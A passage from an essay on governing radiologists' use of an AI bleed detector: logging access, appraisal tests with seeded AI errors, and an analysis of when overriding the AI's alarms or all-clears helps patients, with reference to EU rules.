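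A patient-safety team outside the radiology department's management would see the full logs, and each radiologist would see their own. The head of radiology would see figures for the whole department. Managers would learn who made a particular error only in circumstances announced beforehand, such as falsified records or repeated failures after retraining. The hospital should get legal advice on whether a patient's lawyer could obtain the logs, since radiologists will behave as if a lawyer could.

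Reading times would be worth watching. If radiologists suddenly spend half as long on scans that the AI has cleared, they may have stopped looking carefully. They may also just have become faster, so the hospital should review more scans before concluding that they are careless. If the hospital later uses the AI for cancer, it should keep the logs for longer than the EU's six-month minimum, because those errors take longer to come to light.

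AI errors in routine work are too rare for a hospital to appraise each radiologist fairly on how they handle them. If the AI missed 100 bleeds a year, each of 12 radiologists would see about eight. The hospital could instead give every radiologist 80 old scans a year, including 20 that the AI got wrong. Radiologists would see the AI's result for half of the scans it got wrong and half of those it got right. This would take each person a little over five hours.

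Pooled across the department, the test would give 120 readings of cases the AI got wrong with its result shown and 120 without it, enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60%. One person's score would be much less precise. A radiologist who accepted four of ten wrong results might have a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. One year's score should therefore guide coaching, and only a pattern over several years should affect promotion. The test could also understate over-reliance, because it contains far more AI errors than real work does, which may make people unusually alert.

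The appraisal would assess how often people reject wrong AI advice and accept right advice, and how good their reasons for disagreeing are in reviewed cases. It would leave out log-ins, override rates and the number of error reports. The hospital couldn't ignore how many scans people read, but it could set a target that leaves time for checking and give no credit for exceeding it.

### When the AI is better than the people overriding it

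One objection is that much of this could do harm. Most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and in one trial a language model working alone outscored the doctors who used it. If professionals usually make good advice worse, protecting their overrides would lead to more mistakes. This objection becomes stronger as AI improves.

Accepting every alarm can be better for patients even when most overrides are correct. Radiologists at the hospital dismiss 867 alarms a year, of which 810 are false and 57 are real bleeds. If missing a bleed does 20 times as much harm as reporting one that isn't there, those 57 misses do as much harm as 1,140 false findings, whereas accepting every dismissed alarm would add only 810.

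Unlike dismissing an alarm, overriding an all-clear does more good than harm. Radiologists report a bleed on 231 scans that the AI cleared, and they are right on only 60 of them. But catching those 60 bleeds is worth 1,200 false findings, far more than the 171 they make. The hospital should therefore encourage radiologists to question all-clears and make it harder to dismiss alarms, for example by requiring a second radiologist to agree. Encouraging or discouraging all overrides would make one of these two kinds of decision worse.

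This answers the objection only where people make a measurable contribution. Elsewhere the objection is right, and an employer should stop encouraging overrides and give its experts other work. EU law would still require the employer to keep the ability to override a high-risk system. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error in order to keep decisions in human hands. That may be a good reason to accept a few worse decisions in a court, where people may care who judges them. It is a weaker reason in radiology, where the patient is harmed by the error and probably cares most about whether someone finds the bleed.
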